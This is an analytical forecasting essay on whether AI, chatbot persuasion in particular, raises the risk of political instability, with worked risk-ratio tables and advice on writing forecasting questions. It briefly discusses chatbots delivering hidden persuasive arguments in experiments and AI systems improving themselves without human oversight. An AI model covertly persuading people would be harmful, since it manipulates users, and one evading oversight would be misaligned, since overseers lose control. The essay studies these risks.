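Control of AI is split in a way that was rare for earlier media. Makrehchi argues that in each wave of computing, use spread widely while a few large firms dominated production, and open-source software remained a counterweight. Most people use chatbots that belong to a handful of companies, much as Americans in the 1930s listened to private stations whose owners could take a demagogue off the air. Elsewhere the state sets the limits. Jedlička notes that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, which fits China's binding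 rules for generative AI. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are more like printing in the Holy Roman Empire, because a ban in one territory does not stop people in the next. Open models should raise the risk of instability most where the state is weak and armed groups already exist.

People have adopted AI faster than any of the earlier media. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, and over 100 million of them were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That is about a fifth of the world's adults. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, while BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says six, probably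 because one counts from Facebook's launch in 2004 and the other from its opening to the general public in 2006. In the United States, 40 percent of employees used AI at work by 2025, twice the share in 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The country probably passed the threshold for mass adoption, a quarter of adults, in about 2024.

Fast adoption gives governments, schools and newspapers less time to adjust, although the lags between earlier media and instability did not shorten as adoption sped up. Where people adopt AI may matter more than how fast they do. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that use has grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. Many of these countries have a high normal rate of instability, so the same risk ratio would add more onsets there. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the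 ten-year risk from 34 to 46 percent where the normal rate is 4 percent a year, but from 2 to 3 percent where it is 0.2 percent.

Governments can also use AI against their opponents. Mobile phones helped the authorities in Iraq because civilians could inform in private, and AI could search millions of messages without informers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI surveillance might make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Creating such a regime could count as an adverse regime change, but the regime would then reduce the number of later onsets of instability.

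### How much should history count?

The best measurements support people who expect modest effects. Openly partisan newspapers changed hardly any votes, leaving Facebook for six weeks changed political attitudes very little, and eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot moved opinions by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation. Makrehchi adds that no past technology caused a permanent break, because each became governable once new laws and institutions caught up.

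Makrehchi's standard is low, however, because a society can absorb a technology after decades of violence. Printing would meet the standard even if it had caused the Thirty Years' War. The causal studies better support the modest view, although ten cases are too few to rule out a risk ratio of 2.

Someone can accept all those measurements and still expect serious effects later. Persuasion may work mainly through parties, churches and schools, which take years to form or change. Luther published his theses 67 years after Gutenberg set up his press. The clearest effect of 3G on opinion, lower confidence in government, appeared in data covering a decade. A two-month experiment could not detect either kind of change.

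This argument depends on whether persuasion accumulates. If people had one conversation with a persuasive AI every month, each had the same effect as the first, and the effects faded as fast as Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the total shift in opinion would level off at roughly three or four times the effect of a single conversation. But later conversations probably persuade less, because the person has already heard the best arguments. The eight-week field experiment also showed no sign that the effect grew over time. A year-long experiment with a companion chatbot would be the best test.

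The view that the effects are delayed also needs a deadline, because a forecast that they will come "eventually" can never be proved wrong. Others could check a forecast that the yearly risk will double after 2031, for example.

The most radical view is that none of these cases is a reliable guide. Hendrycks and colleagues think that comparing AI with the printing press is useful for its cultural effects but misses the danger to national security, and that nuclear, chemical and biological technology is a closer match. All ten earlier media carried messages between people. AI can also write the messages, do the jobs of the people who read them and perhaps one day replace the soldiers who protect a government. In Nepal and Madagascar in 2025, soldiers decided whether the government survived. A government with automated security forces would not have to worry about soldiers changing sides, and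 the history of newspapers and radio has no example of that situation.

The argument that "this time is different" has some merit, but it can be used to justify any forecast, whether a risk ratio of 0.2 or 20. If somebody points out that current chatbots have little effect on elections, its proponents can reply that future ones will be more capable, and they can give the same reply every year. The argument is useful only if they identify the feature that differs, say whether it raises or lowers the risk, and specify what would count against their claim.

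Makrehchi proposes five tests that partly meet this requirement. AI would be leaving the historical pattern if:

- simple trends stopped predicting how well models perform;
- systems improved themselves without human oversight;
- harm grew faster than audits and incident reports could reduce it;
- computing power, energy and data stopped being limits;
- AI overwhelmed labour markets, schools and the law within months, when they need years to adapt.

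The last of these bears most directly on politics. None of the five has a numerical threshold, so two people could look at the same labour market in 2028 and disagree about whether it had passed. Even a clear break with past technology would not show whether the risk of instability had risen or fallen. A fair forecast gives this view some weight and allows for a wide range of outcomes, including some in which AI makes governments harder to overthrow.

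### Jobs and power as rival routes to unrest

AI could unsettle a country without changing anyone's political opinions. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose income depends on the AI industry and people who lose work or status because of it. Many of the people AI displaces are professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites, the skilled manual workers who broke textile machines in 1811–12. Jedlička also points out that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it.

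The precedents are not very alarming. Jedlička treats the Luddites and the Swing rioters as classic examples of resistance to machines, but their direct impact was often short-lived, and neither movement came close to an instability onset. He thinks the European Union's stronger social protection may help it absorb job losses. He explains why mass unemployment could be dangerous, but he doesn't show that AI will cause it.

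Forecasters think a sudden collapse in jobs is unlikely this decade. In mid-2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 6 percent chance that employment in American finance and professional services would fall by more than 1 percent in any month before 2030, though only 11 people had contributed. Its longer-term forecasts are more pessimistic. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss a possible fall in total American employment by 2035, which official projections do not expect. If the short-term and longer-term forecasts are both right, most of the danger from job losses would come in the second half of a ten-year forecast.

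The concentration of power could matter even more. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* (Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways AI might push a country towards authoritarian rule: inequality, a polluted information environment, splits within the elite, weak regulation and polarisation. Only two of these depend much on messages. On inequality, the paper suggests that a state funded by AI profits would need less income tax from its workers, as oil states do. The Arab uprisings suggest that such a state might be undemocratic but stable, since the rich oil monarchies survived while several poorer republics fell.

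Snell and colleagues also scored 27 countries on how well their institutions could withstand these pressures, from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. The top ten were all liberal democracies, and polarisation was the weakest area for every country in the top two-thirds. The ranking partly reflects the design, which deliberately penalises authoritarian states more heavily. It also depends on how the five area scores are combined. New Zealand falls from 10th to 19th if a bad score in one area counts for more. The index is a pilot, and nobody has tested whether it predicts anything.

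Experts also seem to worry more about concentrated power than about false information. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. On average, they gave an 18.0 percent chance that AI-driven concentration of power would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, compared with 12.8 percent for false information. Even with sensible precautions, they put the risk from concentrated power and the risk from inequality and unemployment at 11 percent each.

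The gap between 18.0 and 12.8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncertainty ranges overlap. The "false information" category also covered only errors that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate category, which 22.1 percent of the experts named among their top three worries, almost as many as the 23.5 percent who named concentrated power. So the survey supports the view that persuasion is one of several ways AI could cause trouble, but only weakly supports the view that it is a minor one.

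### Published forecasts

No published forecast gives the chance that AI persuasion will cause an instability onset. The closest one comes from a regular survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the world's ten largest economies to stay about the same through 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which rates countries' democracy each year, classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian.

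For a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, however, the median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight countries would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Experts who gave higher numbers mostly cited surveillance, censorship and repression.

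These answers imply a surprisingly high risk for each country. If the eight countries had equal and independent risks, each would need about a 12 percent chance of becoming authoritarian to produce a 25 percent chance of two or more doing so. That would also give a 6 percent chance of three or more, close to the experts' 5 percent. A 12 percent risk over 14 years is about 0.9 percent a year. The implied risk could be different if countries might become authoritarian together, but the average per country could not be below about 6 percent by 2040.

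Several other forecasts cover outcomes broader or much deadlier than political instability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the chance that AI would cause measurable systemic damage to society, and attributed its high figure to a broad definition that includes the erosion of democracy.

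| Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | May–June 2026 | Two or more of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | About 25 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | 62 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI models | September 2026 | An AI-caused catastrophe kills 10 percent of humanity by 2030 | 0.47 percent |
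| Saeri and colleagues, experts | Late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power by 2030 | 18.0 percent |
| FutureSearch | 2026 | Systemic damage to society by 2046 | 59 percent |
| Metaculus, site users | By June 2026 | Sharp monthly fall in American knowledge-sector jobs before 2030 | 6 percent |

The probabilities run from under 1 percent to over 60 percent mainly because they are for different outcomes. Saeri and colleagues, for example, counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, while the AI models estimated the probability of hundreds of millions of deaths. For the event that kills 50 people, forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and critical infrastructure failures as the cause, followed by military systems.

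*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that changing a question's wording can substantially change the answers. The surveys are most useful for comparing scenarios, since the same people answer the same question about each one.

### A worked forecast

The following forecast is for an average country over ten years. It starts from the normal rate of instability, 2 percent a year or 18.3 percent over ten years, and adjusts it for the possible effect of AI. The adjustment uses four risk ratios that cover most of the historical range, weighted by how likely each seems. The weights are illustrative, but the weighted average ratio is 1.21, almost the same as the historical central value.

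Each ratio multiplies the yearly risk, not the ten-year risk. A ratio of 1.5 raises the yearly risk from 2 to 3 percent, which makes the ten-year risk 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3 percent. The forecast is the sum of the ten-year risks, each multiplied by its weight.

| Risk ratio | Weight | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk | Weight × ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, AI mostly helps governments | 0.2 | 1.6 percent | 14.9 percent | 2.98 |
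| 1, no overall effect | 0.4 | 2 percent | 18.3 percent | 7.32 |
| 1.5, top of the historical range | 0.3 | 3 percent | 26.3 percent | 7.88 |
| 2, an open medium in a divided country | 0.1 | 4 percent | 33.5 percent | 3.35 |
| Forecast | 1.0 | | | 21.5 percent |

AI therefore adds about 3.2 percentage points, or one extra onset for every 31 countries over ten years.

If a stable democracy's normal rate is 0.2 percent a year, its ten-year risk is 2.0 percent. The same four ratios give 1.6, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 percent, and the weighted forecast is 2.4 percent. AI adds 0.4 percentage points, or about one extra onset for every 240 such countries over ten years.

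The rate of 0.2 percent is a cautious assumption. About twenty countries were already rich democracies in 1955. In the roughly 1,400 country-years since, they have had one clear onset, in Northern Ireland, and one disputed onset, in the United States in 2025. That is between 0.07 and 0.14 percent a year. Evidence on current trends is mixed. Democracy Without Borders reports that the EIU's full democracies remained very stable in 2025. But Nord and colleagues find that democracy for the average citizen of western Europe and North America is at its lowest level in over 50 years, mainly because of the United States.

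The expert panel's estimate for rapid AI progress, about 0.9 percent a year, is more than four times the assumed rate, a ratio well outside the range in the table. If a forecaster gives that scenario a one-in-five chance and uses the normal rate otherwise, the ten-year risk for a stable democracy rises from 2.4 to 3.3 percent. The two outcomes are not identical, since a country can have a civil war without becoming authoritarian, but the comparison shows how much the forecast depends on the speed of AI progress.

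The weights cover only the effects that new media have had, including coordination and the rise of new trades. Large job losses would be an additional cause of instability. If they multiplied the yearly risk by a further 1.2, the forecast for an average country would rise from 21.5 to 25.2 percent.

### Which weights matter most

The 0.3 weight on a ratio of 1.5 accounts for the largest part of the increase, about 2.4 points. But the forecast is most sensitive to the weight on the highest ratio, 2. Moving 0.1 of the weight from "no effect" to a ratio of 2 adds 1.5 points, while moving it to 1.5 adds 0.8 and moving it to 0.8 subtracts 0.3. Replacing the ratio of 2 with a ratio of 5, at the same weight of 0.1, would raise the forecast to 24.7 percent.

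People who disagree about history would choose different weights. The next table shows what each view might imply.

| View | Weights | Average country | Stable democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest effects | 0.3 on 0.8, 0.5 on 1, 0.2 on 1.5 | 18.9 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Serious effects at once | 0.1 on 0.8, 0.2 on 1, 0.4 on 1.5, 0.3 on 2 | 25.7 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Serious effects after five years | The same, but a ratio of 1 for the first five years | 22.2 percent | 2.5 percent |
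| AI is too different | 0.25 each on 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 | 31.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

If a serious effect is delayed by five years, a ten-year forecast misses much of it, so the delayed view differs from the worked forecast by less than a percentage point. Over 25 years, the delayed view gives a 50 percent risk, compared with 40 percent for the modest view. Giving the last view a tenth of the weight and the worked forecast the rest would produce 22.5 percent.

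Under every view in the table, the risk of instability is several times higher for an average country than for a stable democracy. A forecaster with limited time should therefore estimate the country's normal rate of instability before adjusting the weights for AI.

### What evidence should change the forecast

Forecasters can update the weights with new data on onsets by multiplying each weight by the probability of seeing those data if its risk ratio were true, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If they follow 150 stable countries for three years, or 450 country-years, the normal rate predicts 9 onsets, and risk ratios of 0.8, 1.5 and 2 predict 7.2, 13.5 and 18.

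| Onsets in three years | New weights on 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2 | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 21.5 percent |
| 9 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.18, 0.01 | 19.1 percent |
| 15 | 0.02, 0.17, 0.63, 0.18 | 25.9 percent |

Three years with an ordinary number of onsets would remove most of the support for a ratio of 2. Fifteen onsets in that time would be strong evidence that the world had become less stable, since chance alone would produce that many only about 4 percent of the time. They would be weaker evidence that AI was the cause, because the global rate has risen and fallen before for other reasons. A larger rise in countries that use AI heavily than in neighbours that use it less would be more convincing.

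Evidence about how AI works could arrive sooner:

- More weight on 1.5 and 2: a long experiment in which the effects of a companion chatbot keep growing, or campaigns that get ten times as many people to answer their chatbots.
- More weight on 1: further field experiments with effects as small as those of the hidden arguments about basic income, especially if they last a year or more and use newer models.
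- More weight on 0.8: governments taking control of the chatbots most of their citizens use, or using AI to break up protests before they grow.

Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. Good results in any of these should count for more than another experiment in which a chatbot beats a debater, since forecasters already know that it can.

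### Writing a question that has an answer

Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios, whom Political Wire's *New Signs of Rising Risk* (2026) quotes, thinks it "likely — not certain" that society-level disruptions will come by 2028. This may be right, but it has no probability and no definition of a disruption, so nobody will be able to say whether it was a good forecast. A question that people can score needs a place, a period, an outcome with a threshold, and a named source that will decide. For example:

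*Will an instability onset, as the Political Instability Task Force defines it, begin in Kenya between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036?*

The question should also name the datasets for deaths and regime scores, with a substitute in case one of them stops being updated. It has to settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether Polity's 2025 downgrade of the United States was an onset, because that decides whether another event soon afterwards would count as a new one.

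The choice of source can reverse the answer to whether democracy is declining. V-Dem found 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025. For the same year, Democracy Without Borders reports that the EIU's count of full and flawed democracies rose from 77 to 80. Only two countries fell to a lower category, and Angola was the only one that became authoritarian. The measures differ because V-Dem tracks movement in either direction, while a country's EIU category changes only when it crosses a threshold.

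Keeping strictly to a forecasting question's wording lets other people trust the score, though it sometimes has the annoying result of excluding an event close to what the question was about. The expert panel was asked when the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

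Forecasting questions should not include the phrase "because of AI persuasion", since causes are hard to establish, and historians still argue about whether pamphlets caused the English civil war. The panel instead asked about the same outcome under different rates of AI progress. The difference between the answers shows how much the forecasters think AI matters. To estimate the effect of persuasion in particular, forecasters could compare two scenarios with equally capable AI, one of which has a ban on undisclosed political persuasion by chatbots.

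The outcome of a single question can't show whether 21.5 percent was a better forecast than 18.3 percent. Forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 18.3 percent forecast scores better if no onset occurs (0.033 against 0.046), and the 21.5 percent forecast scores better if one does (0.616 against 0.667). Asking the question about 150 average countries would help only a little, because the two forecasts predict 27 and 32 onsets, and chance alone would typically move the total by about five.

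Forecasters can learn more quickly from questions about the steps in the argument. They could forecast whether, by the end of 2028, a randomised experiment lasting at least a year will find that ordinary use of a persuasive chatbot shifts political opinions by more than 0.2 standard deviations. They could also forecast whether, in the 2028 American election, more than 10 percent of voters who get a text from a campaign will reply to its chatbot.
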